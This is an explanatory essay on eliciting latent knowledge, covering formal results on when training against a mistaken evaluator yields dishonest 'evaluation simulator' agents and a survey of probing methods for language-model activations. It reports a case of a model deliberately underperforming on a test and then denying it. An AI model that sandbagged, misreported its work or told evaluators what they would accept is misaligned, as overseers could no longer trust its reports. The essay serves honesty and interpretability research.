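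"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" rejects any method that would fail in even one plausible situation, however rare, so its counterexamples do not predict what ordinary training will produce. Christiano put the chance that some method works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outside proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* advised entrants that better data would probably not be enough, and that training would have to depend on the model's internal structure as well as its behaviour. According to *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but most of the proposals explored approaches it had already considered.

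### An honest answer and a true one

Friedl and colleagues restate the problem with causal influence diagrams, which are Bayesian networks with added variables for an agent's decisions and for the reward it receives in training. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. Variables with such arrows are observable for the agent, and all others are latent. Variables can also be observable or latent for the developers.

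In one of their examples, an agent answers questions about the weather from readings of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects these readings, so the agent may be able to infer it. But because nobody measures sunshine, the developers can't make the reward depend directly on whether the sun was shining.

Two models of the world are needed to define an honest answer: $\mathcal{M}^*$, which describes the environment as it is, and $\mathcal{M}^A$, which describes it as the agent believes it to be. An answer $y$ to a question about a variable $Y$ is truthful if $Y = y$. It is honest if, for every possible value $\hat y$,

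$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid \mathbf{pa}^D) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = \hat y \mid \mathbf{pa}^D),$$

where $\mathbf{pa}^D$ stands for everything the agent observes when it makes its decision $D$. An honest answer is therefore the agent's best guess.

Suppose a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If he repeats one of their mistakes, his call is honest but false. Another referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes they took bribes, so he ignores their report and makes a bad call. He is honest too, although he had all the information he needed.

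The definition doesn't require the agent to say how confident it is. If it assigns 40% to sun, 30% to rain and 30% to fog, the honest answer is "sun", even though the agent puts the chance of no sun at 60%. Friedl and colleagues chose a definition based on single answers partly because language models usually assert facts instead of listing probabilities.

They also prove that, under suitable conditions, a sufficiently capable agent's honest answers are always true if its observations determine the answer. Rewarding true answers would then reward honesty, if the evaluator can tell which answers are true.

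Economists have long known how to reward honesty in a particular transaction. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This works because the winner gets the object, whereas a language model in everyday use may receive no reward for an honest answer. Training therefore has to produce honesty that persists without a reward.

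### When the engineer misses a bug

Friedl and colleagues apply these definitions to an agent that checks computer code. Let $Y$ be whether a piece of code is correct, $E$ a human engineer's verdict and $D$ the agent's answer. The agent earns a reward of 1 if $D = E$ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose some of the training examples contain a bug that is evident from the code, but the engineer approves 80% of them. The agent has learned to recognise the bug, so its honest answer is "incorrect". That answer receives an average reward of 0.2, while "correct" receives 0.8, so training favours the false answer.

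This is the situation in their Theorem 5.1. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and behaves as an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, on some training distribution, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth, given what the agent observes:

$$\arg\max_y P(E = y \mid Q, \mathbf{pa}^D) \;\neq\; \arg\max_y P(Y = y \mid Q, \mathbf{pa}^D),$$

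where $Q$ is the question. A robustly capable agent earns the highest possible average reward on every distribution in question, so it has to give the evaluator's likely verdict. Random mistakes do not have this effect. If the engineer pressed the wrong button one time in ten whatever the code, "incorrect" would still earn 0.9 for the buggy examples.

The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the agent makes a single decision, the best policy varies with the circumstances, and the agent's answer affects nothing else that influences the reward. The proof uses the earlier result about observations that settle the question, such as a visible bug, to show that the agent does not believe the answer it gives. The proof as written does not cover questions that the evidence leaves uncertain, although a similar argument would probably work for many of them.

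"Dishonest" is also a strict label here. An honest agent must be honest in every answer, so an agent that misreports one kind of bug counts as dishonest even if it is honest about everything else.

Suppose the developers now remove every example that the engineer gets wrong. An honest agent, which reports whether code is correct, and an evaluation simulator, which predicts the engineer's verdict, both earn full reward in training. If someone later submits code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find, the honest agent answers "incorrect" and the evaluation simulator answers "correct".

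Theorem 5.2 generalises this example. It applies when training rewards agreement with the evaluator's best guess, the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but would make some elsewhere, and the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training. Such a strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares the goal of giving the true answer with the goal of matching the evaluator. The evaluator is always right on the training distributions, so the same policies are optimal for both goals there. An agent that always tries to match the evaluator performs perfectly in training, so the indifferent strategy may produce it. Where the evaluator errs, this agent gives the wrong answer even though it can work out the right one. Friedl and colleagues treat this as a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which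 an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

Better labels therefore change the conclusion from "every capable agent is dishonest" to "a capable agent may be dishonest".

### What an honest training method could still use

Theorem 5.2 depends heavily on its indifference condition. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. This condition can hold regardless of how likely each agent is, so the theorem is compatible with a method that almost always produces honest agents.

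In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues claim that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. This claim is broader than their theorem. A training algorithm that uses only behaviour could still tend towards simpler or faster computations, and if that tendency reliably favoured honest agents, the algorithm would not be indifferent. Christiano and colleagues tried to create such a tendency with penalties. They did not find a penalty that they could show would work in every case, but that does not prove that none exists.

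We can't tell from cases of dishonest behaviour in real models how common evaluation simulators are. *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* cites a case in which OpenAI's model o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional test and then denied it. The false denial shows that a model's reports about itself can be unreliable, but o3 may have been predicting what an evaluator would accept, or it may have had some other reason.

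The theorem also does not rule out training that uses internal states. If developers could change the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond without changing the predicted video, a direct translator's answer would change but a simple human simulator's would not. Training could then reward answers that change. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which analyse a model's internal computation, to provide this feedback. Developers would first need a reliable way to identify beliefs. Researchers have tried searching activations for truth without labels, testing methods on "quirky" models with known false answers, and training verbalizers.

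Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers use the same variables, which rules out ontology mismatch. This makes the problem easier, and it means the risk in Theorem 5.2 does not come from difficulty in translating concepts. The definition of honesty also depends on this assumption. If the agent's model has no variable for miasma, the formula assigns no probability to "there was miasma at the party", so no answer counts as honest or dishonest.

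### A belief to report

Christiano and colleagues list signs that together would make a strong case that a model knew the answer it failed to give, though they don't formally define knowledge. One sign is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and that this helps the model perform its task better. The model must therefore use the information as well as store it. In doubtful cases, they rely on human judgement.

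When a reader of the report asked online whether any existing model's latent knowledge was fully known, the replies differed on how simple a model can be and still have latent knowledge. One reply was "no" even for small language models, but a tentative "yes" for a linear regression whose inputs people have chosen. Another was that a linear regression has no latent knowledge, but that a network of three purely linear layers and a two-layer network that solves many related problems both do.

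The linear network is a revealing case, because it can do nothing that a linear regression can't. If its layers multiply an input $x$ by the matrices $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$ in turn, then

$$W_3\big(W_2(W_1 x)\big) = (W_3 W_2 W_1)\,x = Wx,$$

so a single matrix $W$ gives the same output for every input. The network differs only in the intermediate results it computes. Anyone who credits the network but not the regression with latent knowledge must therefore locate that knowledge in the internal steps.

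One of the replies added that the problem as stated applies only to quite capable models, which can discuss hypothetical cases. An examiner can check that such a model understands "the diamond is still in the room" before calling a wrong answer dishonest. It is harder to say what a simpler model knows.

Friedl and colleagues start with an agent that already has beliefs in the form of $\mathcal{M}^A$. They justify this partly with a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent must have learned an accurate causal model of its environment if it performs optimally however that environment changes. But their definition of an agent covers anything that assigns a policy to each possible set of circumstances, including an impossibly large lookup table. If all the table's entries were optimal, the theorem would imply that it had learned an accurate model too, but this would give people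 who deny that such a table knows anything no reason to change their minds.

One could stipulate that the family database believes whatever its engine can derive. "Ape is Bart's ancestor" would then be an honest answer, but only because the stipulation defines the database's beliefs by its answers. The distinction between honesty and truthfulness explains more when there is evidence that a system has a belief that could differ from what it reports.

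## What a probe finds and what it supplies

Evidence that a model believes one thing and reports another can't come from its reports alone, so researchers often use a probe to look for it in the model's activations. The debate over what probes show began with grammar, where people can at least agree on the right answers.

### Training a probe

The word "love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love music". To find out whether a language model's activations distinguish the two, a researcher runs thousands of sentences through the model and saves each word's activation vector at one layer. People label every word with its part of speech. The researcher then trains a classifier to predict the labels from the vectors, without changing the model's parameters, and judges the result by the classifier's accuracy on sentences left out of the training.

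The simplest classifier is a linear probe. With two labels and an activation vector $h$, it computes

$$p(\text{noun} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the number $b$. If $h = (2, 1)$, $w = (1.5, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$, the weighted sum is 1.5 and the probability is about 0.82. With more labels, the probe has one row of weights for each and computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$, where softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Larger probes insert hidden layers, which let them respond to combinations of entries that no weighted sum can capture.

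In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained both kinds of probe to assign one of 45 part-of-speech labels to each word, using activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model. The linear probe labeled 97.2% of words correctly. Hewitt and Liang asked whether such a score means that the activations encode parts of speech, or only that the probe has learned to assign them.

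### Information the sentence already held

Mutual information seems a natural way to settle this, but it gives an awkward answer. If activations $R$ depend only on a sentence $S$, then for any property $T$ of the sentence,

$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S).$$

This is the data-processing inequality. Computation can lose information about $T$, but it can't add any.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applied the data processing inequality to BERT. Because BERT computes its activations from the sentence, they can't contain more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. The paper also assumed that different sentences always produce different activations, which is very likely when the vectors have so many possible values. An ideal reader could then reconstruct the sentence from the activations, so no information is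 lost either. It follows, without using a probe, that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does by this measure.

Pimentel and colleagues also rejected the choice between encoding and learning. A probe $q$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R),$$

where $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the average of $-\log_2 q(t \mid r)$, the probe's penalty for the correct label. A more accurate probe usually gives a tighter bound, so on their view researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex.

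The experiments compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever the context. For English parts of speech, the probe reduced the uncertainty from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, so context accounted for only 0.16 bits. In six of the eleven languages, the estimates for BERT were no better than for fastText, and in most of those six they were slightly worse. BERT's activations cannot actually contain less information about part of speech than fastText's vectors, because the activations determine the word. The estimated gain from context was sometimes negative because the probes had too little data to find all the information, which suggests that a probe's limits affect the result.

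The inequality also gives a model no credit for facts it has memorised, because an ideal reader who knew every manufacturer could judge "Volvo Buses makes the Volvo B58" without any activations. As with Bart's great-grandparent, the measure needs a fact that varies. Suppose there were many copies of the model that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on fictional biographies, each trained on text with a different, randomly chosen employer for Anya Forger. A question about her employer would be the same for every copy, so it would give no information about which employer appeared in a given copy's training text. The activations might give that information, which would have to come from training.

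### A ciphertext and its key

How much information an activation carries also depends on what the reader already has. The reply to Flint about the shipping container was constructed like a one-time pad, an encryption method. To send a secret bit $A$, the sender tosses a coin to choose a key bit $B$ and transmits $C = A \oplus B$, which is 1 when $A$ and $B$ differ.

| Message $A$ | Key $B$ | Transmitted $C$ |
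|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the message is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the four rows are equally likely. An eavesdropper who sees $C = 1$ can narrow the possibilities to the second row, where the message is 0, and the third, where it is 1, and so gains zero bits of information about the message. A recipient who also holds $B$ can compute $A = C \oplus B$ and gains the whole bit. The key alone gives no information about the message either.

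Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) write in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* that perfect secrecy is essentially impossible against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The one-time pad is an exception. If the sender uses a fresh random key as long as the message, no amount of computation helps the eavesdropper.

Suppose a network's activations hold $C$ and a probe has to report $A$. If the network drew a new key for every input and kept no trace of it, no probe could do better than chance on new inputs. If it used the same key throughout, one labelled example would reveal the key, since $B = A \oplus C$. The probe would then recover every later message correctly from the activations, using a key that came from the labels.

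Good accuracy on new cases is evidence that the activations carry information about the label, because a probe cannot create information about labels it has never seen. The probe can, however, supply the rule for reading the label from the activations, and that rule may be as short as flipping one bit or as long as a dictionary.

### Random labels as a control

Most words in new sentences also appear in the training sentences, so a probe could recognise "pizza" and repeat the label it usually had. To measure how well a probe can perform this way, Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks. They gave each distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "pizza" might be a verb in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to identify the word from the activations and memorise its label.

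They call the accuracy on real labels minus the accuracy on random ones selectivity.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe gained 0.1 points on the real labels and more than 21 on the random ones. It used little of its extra capacity to label parts of speech, and reducing the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered its accuracy on that task.

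On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% and a probe without one scored 89.0%. But the larger probe scored 93.0% on the random version of the task, so its selectivity was negative. A researcher who rejected it for that reason might miss grammatical information that the smaller probe cannot extract.

Control tasks can also change how researchers compare layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps a probe guess the part of speech. The second layer might represent parts of speech just as well.

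Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, although knowing a language includes a good deal of it. They point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table with no trained weights. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Its method, which uses prompts as probes, scored 74.48% on a control task, about 20 points below its score on real parts of speech. That gap made it the least selective method in the comparison by the usual measure, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

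Selectivity, the probe's score on the grammatical task minus its score on the control task, compares how well one probe learns two rules from the same activations. If the probe learns the grammatical rule much better, the activations make that rule easier to find than an arbitrary assignment of labels to words. The subtraction does not separate the probe's contribution from the model's, because the control score also depends on the model. The random labels depend on which word is present, and the activations contain that information.

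Researchers still use the idea, with controls chosen for the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will produce a successful answer when transplanted. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. On a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1, the real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position cannot explain the whole result.

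### The cost of teaching a probe

Two probes can reach the same accuracy after very different amounts of training. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that difference in bits. They imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in the shortest possible message. A good probe lets her encode the labels in fewer bits, but Bob needs the probe too, so the total includes the bits needed to describe it.

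In their online code, Alice sends a first block of $t_1$ labels without any compression. Both of them train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. With $K$ possible labels and $S$ blocks, the total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(\text{block } i+1 \mid \text{activations}),$$

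where $\theta_i$ stands for the probe's parameters after training on the first $i$ blocks.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and a probe that has found the pattern gives each correct label a probability of 0.95, so that encoding it takes 0.074 bits. If the probe needs 100 examples to find the pattern, the message takes about $100 + 900 \times 0.074 \approx 167$ bits. If it needs 500, the message takes about 537 bits, though the final accuracy is the same. In the example of the reused key, the first label reveals the rule and the rest take almost no bits, whereas a table of random labels has to be encoded word by word.

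Description length gave more sensible results than accuracy. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, Voita and Titov found that a large probe scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on random labels. Accuracy alone would suggest that the layer encodes the random labels better. But the real labels took 173,000 bits to send, and the random ones took 302,000. On the next layer up, the real labels took 96,000 bits and the random ones 515,000. When they tried ten sizes and shapes of probe on the lowest layer, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight, but description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

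A second code, whose length includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights directly, gave similar results and pruned unnecessary units. After pruning, the two hidden layers had 33 to 75 units each for real labels and 137 to 481 for random ones. Alice and Bob still have to agree in advance on a type of probe and a way to train it, so the code length depends on those choices as well as on the activations.

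### Information for a limited reader

Xu and colleagues put the reader into the definition of information. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a class of predictors, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty about a label $Y$ that remains for this class, given activations $X$, is the lowest average penalty that any member can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big].$$

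Usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the reduction that the activations make possible:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}} = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X),$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the uncertainty for the same class without the activations. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. For a smaller class, it need not obey the data-processing inequality.

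A staircase light shows how data can carry information that a linear probe can't extract. The light has one switch upstairs and one downstairs, and it is on when exactly one switch is up. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be 1 for up and 0 for down, with all four combinations equally likely. The positions determine whether the light is on, so they carry 1 bit about it. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the positions, and raising one switch changes that sum by the same amount wherever the other switch is. But raising a switch turns the light on if the other is down and off if the other is up. The best the probe can do is predict a 50% chance that the light is on every time, so the information it can use is zero.

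Suppose a network layer now passes on both positions and also their product, $X_1X_2$. The state of the light is

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 - 2X_1X_2,$$

which is a weighted sum of the three numbers, so a linear probe can get as close as one likes to the full bit. Shannon's measure is 1 bit before and after. The layer added no information about the light, but it did work that the linear probe could not do.

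A probe with a hidden layer could have computed the product itself. When a linear probe fails and a larger one succeeds, the larger probe may therefore have done the crucial step instead of the network. If a linear probe fails at layer 5 but succeeds at layer 10, the network has computed something between those layers. This justifies the old preference for simple probes better than the idea that simple probes cannot learn. Pimentel and colleagues see no merit in simplicity for measuring mutual information, but they also urge researchers to define ease of extraction, and they mention usable information as a possible attempt at a definition.

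Usable information is an average, so it can hide cases where the activations mislead the probe. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a pointwise version, which gives a value for each example. If a probe assigns the correct label a probability of 0.5 without the activations and 0.25 with them, the value is $\log_2(0.25/0.5) = -1$ bit.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, try to avoid the problem by not training a probe on labels. A separate network compresses groups of activations into a limited set of codes, and they measure how much information the codes for one part of the model's computation give about the codes for another. They say this avoids the confusion that learned probes cause. It does prevent a probe from memorising labels, but the compressor is also trained, and the measurement misses whatever it discards. They sensibly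 draw conclusions only from comparisons within one setting, not from absolute values.

### What an untrained network already offers

A probe may succeed on a network that has learned nothing. The staircase example doesn't require learning, because a network with random weights might happen to compute the product, or something close enough to it. A random layer also usually preserves most of its input.

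Hewitt and Liang tested this by replacing ELMo's contextual layers with an untrained network that received the same trained word vectors. A linear probe gave 96.3% of words the correct part of speech using the untrained network and 96.6% using ELMo's trained second layer, so accuracy alone would suggest that training the contextual layers contributed very little. Selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer, which suggests that the probe relied more on word identity when the network was untrained.

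Description length separates trained from untrained layers more clearly than accuracy does. In a similar comparison by Voita and Titov, a probe on the first contextual layer reached 97.8% accuracy with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones, but sending the labels took 192,000 bits with the trained layer and 294,000 with the random one. Word vectors without context needed 462,000 bits, so even random mixing of neighbouring words helped. But for deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the online code was slightly longer with the untrained layers than with the word vectors alone.

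These models are old, but the baseline has become important again for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers describe a feature from the text that activates it, or have a language model do so, and then test how well the description predicts where else the feature will be active. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues found that in many settings, features from transformers with random weights scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained transformers.

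One reply is that similar scores need not mean similar features. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic examined a small transformer with random weights and found many features that each responded to a single token. They could make little sense of the other features. A single-token feature is easy to describe, and it can appear without training because the token is in the input. Heap and colleagues came to recommend routinely comparing results with those from random networks and measuring how abstract the features are. Either way, a high average score is not enough to show that a dictionary has recovered what the model learned.

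A random network is also a stricter baseline than random noise. Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, converts the activations of a video model into eight symbols without using labels, and finds that different kinds of action produce different mixtures of symbols. Because the video model's parameters stay fixed, Liu attributes any structure in the symbols entirely to what the model learned in training. Keeping the parameters fixed, as ordinary probes also do, does not establish this, because videos of different actions look different and an untrained model would pass on some of those differences. Comparing the symbols with ones made from Gaussian noise does not show how many of the differences were already in the videos.

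### From internal states to a one-word answer

Probes can also track information through a model and show where it disappears. *What do your logits know?* does this for three models that take both images and text. The researchers show a model a picture of simple objects, such as cubes and spheres, and ask for a one-word answer to a question like "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They then train probes on the activations and on the logits, the scores the model gives each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. They put all the questions about a given picture in the same set, either training or test.

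A yes-or-no answer can carry at most 1 bit. The colour of an object, if eight colours are equally likely, amounts to 3 bits, so the answer can't convey it even in principle. The linear probes for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, gave these results:

| What the probe receives | Object's colour | Object's shape | Object's size | Average error in number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12% | 33% | 50% | 2.00 |
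| Activations, best layer | 85% | 100% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Two highest logits | 14% | 37% | 56% | 1.78 |
| Twice as many logits as layers | 85% | 98% | 81% | 1.27 |
| Larger set, only the top 20 visible | 48% | 64% | 67% | 1.55 |

A few dozen logits, taken one step before the model chose its word, still contained nearly everything the probe had found about the object's colour and shape. They contained less of what it had found about the number of other objects, which the question never asked about. When the probe received many more logits, its estimate of that number improved to an average error of 0.84.

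Probes succeed with colour partly because the colour is often named in the question. The researchers therefore separated attributes named in the question from the rest. Probes could recover both kinds from modest sets of logits, but they did better on the named ones.

The paper also says that the two highest logits allow accurate predictions of how much noise the researchers had added to a picture, but its own figures show that the predictions were less accurate than this suggests. In all three models, the prediction error was 0.77 or 0.78, compared with 1.00 for the baseline and 0.01 for predictions from the best layer's activations.

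The bottom row of the table shows results for a setup like a commercial service that shows users only the 20 highest logits. Someone with no access to the activations could still learn more about a picture than the answer contains. For two attributes, the probes did better than chance after about 100 training queries, and improvement levelled off at around 5,000. According to the paper, the attributes that leak this way do not in practice change the probability of "yes" or "no", so information about them can remain almost to the end of the computation without affecting the answer.

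### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists had the same argument about brains. A scanner records changes in blood oxygen across thousands of small blocks of tissue while someone looks at pictures, and a classifier learns to identify what the person saw from the recordings. In *Decoding the Brain*, J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein named the assumption behind many such studies the "decoder's dictum". It holds that if a classifier can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. They argue that the dictum is false.

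Defenders of brain decoding have a good argument for using linear classifiers. A neuron adds up weighted inputs, much as a linear probe does, so another part of the brain could probably extract whatever a linear classifier can. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein reply that this shows only what the brain could do. The classifier also works from the scanner's measurements, which no neuron receives, and it may use a difference that the brain ignores.

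In an experiment that Mark Williams, Sabin Dang and Nancy Kanwisher published in 2007, classifiers could identify an object's category from activity in early visual areas and also from the lateral occipital complex, a region involved in recognising objects. But only the lateral occipital complex showed a stronger pattern when participants answered correctly than when they made a mistake.

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein accept that decoding can support a claim about representation if researchers also connect what they decode to behaviour. One such connection is a correlation between the decoded pattern and correct answers, but something else, such as attention, might both strengthen the pattern and improve the answers. To rule that out, an experimenter would have to change the pattern itself and see whether the answers changed, which is far easier in an artificial network than in a human brain.

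## Whether the model uses what can be read from it

Training rewards correct outputs and seldom penalises a network for keeping unneeded information, so a property that a probe can read may pass through many layers without affecting the answer.

### Properties that could not help with the task

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, created this situation on purpose. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one training set, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the three answers. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equal number of ordinary pairs. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense using each network's activations for new sentences. They repeated the procedure for singular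 subjects and for singular objects.

For one of their networks, the probes had these accuracies, where guessing would give 50%:

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, ordinary pairs | Pretrained word vectors, property constant | Random word vectors, ordinary pairs | Random word vectors, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Number of subject | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
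| Number of object | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Making a property useless for the task never lowered the probes' accuracy by a full point. Starting the model with random word vectors instead of pretrained ones lowered it far more. Much of what the probes detected had therefore come from pretraining the word vectors.

A parser selected the past-tense sentences, but its labels matched the probe's only about 89% of the time, so the selection probably included some present-tense sentences. The researchers avoided this problem with an artificial task in which networks had to determine whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at random into half the strings. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, though it was irrelevant to the answer. They did worse on networks with smaller activation vectors, which performed the task equally well, so spare capacity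 may be one reason networks keep irrelevant information.

These experiments show that a network did not need a property during training, but its answers might still depend on that property. For example, a network trained only on the past tense might respond differently to the present. However, probe accuracy can't measure how much the network relies on a property if the accuracy is the same whether or not the property could have helped in training.

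Recent work on AI agents also leaves open whether the model uses what a probe can read. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, trained probes on a model's activations just before an agent's next action to predict whether the agent needed to condense its history. The probes scored 0.831, where chance is 0.5, compared with 0.758 for predictions from observable data such as the length of the history. Wang and colleagues describe their claims as predictive rather than causal. They then built a controller that condenses the history when a classifier reading these activations predicts the need, so the combined system uses the information whether or not the model alone would.

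### Erasing, replacing and shifting

Suppose a property lies along a direction $v$ of length 1 in the activation vector $h$. To test whether the network uses it, an experimenter can make three kinds of change:

$$\text{erase: } h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v,$$

$$\text{replace: } h' = h + (v \cdot h_{\text{other}} - v \cdot h)\,v,$$

$$\text{shift: } h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Erasing removes the activations' component along $v$. Replacing, often called patching, replaces that component with the one from another input's activations, $h_{\text{other}}$. Shifting, or steering, adds a chosen amount $\alpha$ of $v$.

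For example, suppose a layer outputs $h = (2, 1)$, where the second entry is 1 for the past tense and −1 for the present. A probe can read the tense accurately from $h_2$, but if the next layer computes $3h_1$, changing $h_2$ leaves the result at 6. If the next layer computes $3h_1 + 2h_2$, the result is 8. Erasing the tense by setting $h_2$ to 0 changes the result to 6, and replacing $h_2$ with −1, its value for a present-tense sentence, changes it to 4.

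A change in the output doesn't by itself show that the model uses the property, because almost any damage to a network changes what it does. The experimenter should state in advance which outputs ought to change, in which direction, and which ought to stay the same. Another safeguard is to make an equally large change along a random direction. If that has the same effect, the experiment provides no evidence that the property mattered.

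### Erasing grammar from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used erasure to find out which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until one did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to the step that converts them into words. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions.

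Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. The figure is so high because in this test the words were visible in the input.

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after random removal | Words correct after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
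| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Probes could find the boundaries of phrases, but erasing this information did not lower the model's accuracy. Erasing coarse parts of speech lowered it by about 28 points more than random removal did. To check whether they had removed something other than the part of speech, Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct label separately and retrained the final step. Accuracy rose to 97.3%, so losing the label was enough to explain the drop.

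The evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations is weaker than the researchers' conclusion suggests. The activations of this version of BERT have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves little information of any kind. When the researchers hid each word and had BERT guess it from context, its accuracy fell to 4.7% whether they had removed random directions or the ones that encode grammatical relations. By their own rule, that result provides no evidence that BERT uses those relations.

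Hiding the words also showed more clearly what part-of-speech information does. Erasing this information reduced BERT's accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. BERT began to predict words such as "rotate" in place of "and". A language has few conjunctions, so knowing that one is needed greatly narrows the choice.

Across the six properties, probe accuracy and the effect of erasure were almost uncorrelated. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the result for phrase boundaries is enough to refute the assumption that if a probe can accurately decode a property at some point in the network, the model uses that property there.

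Other layers might still use those boundaries. When BERT had to guess hidden words, erasing information about where phrases start harmed its guesses most at layers 5 and 7. Erasing information about coarse parts of speech did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read that information accurately only towards the end of the network.

The method also erases only what a linear probe can detect. When the researchers left the words visible and removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers still recovered most of it, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. Later layers may have reconstructed the property from neighbouring words or from a form that the linear probes had missed. An erasure with no effect can therefore mean either that the network doesn't use the property or that the erasure failed.

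### Editing an Othello board

Board games allow a much more exact prediction. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move traps an unbroken line of one or more opposing discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

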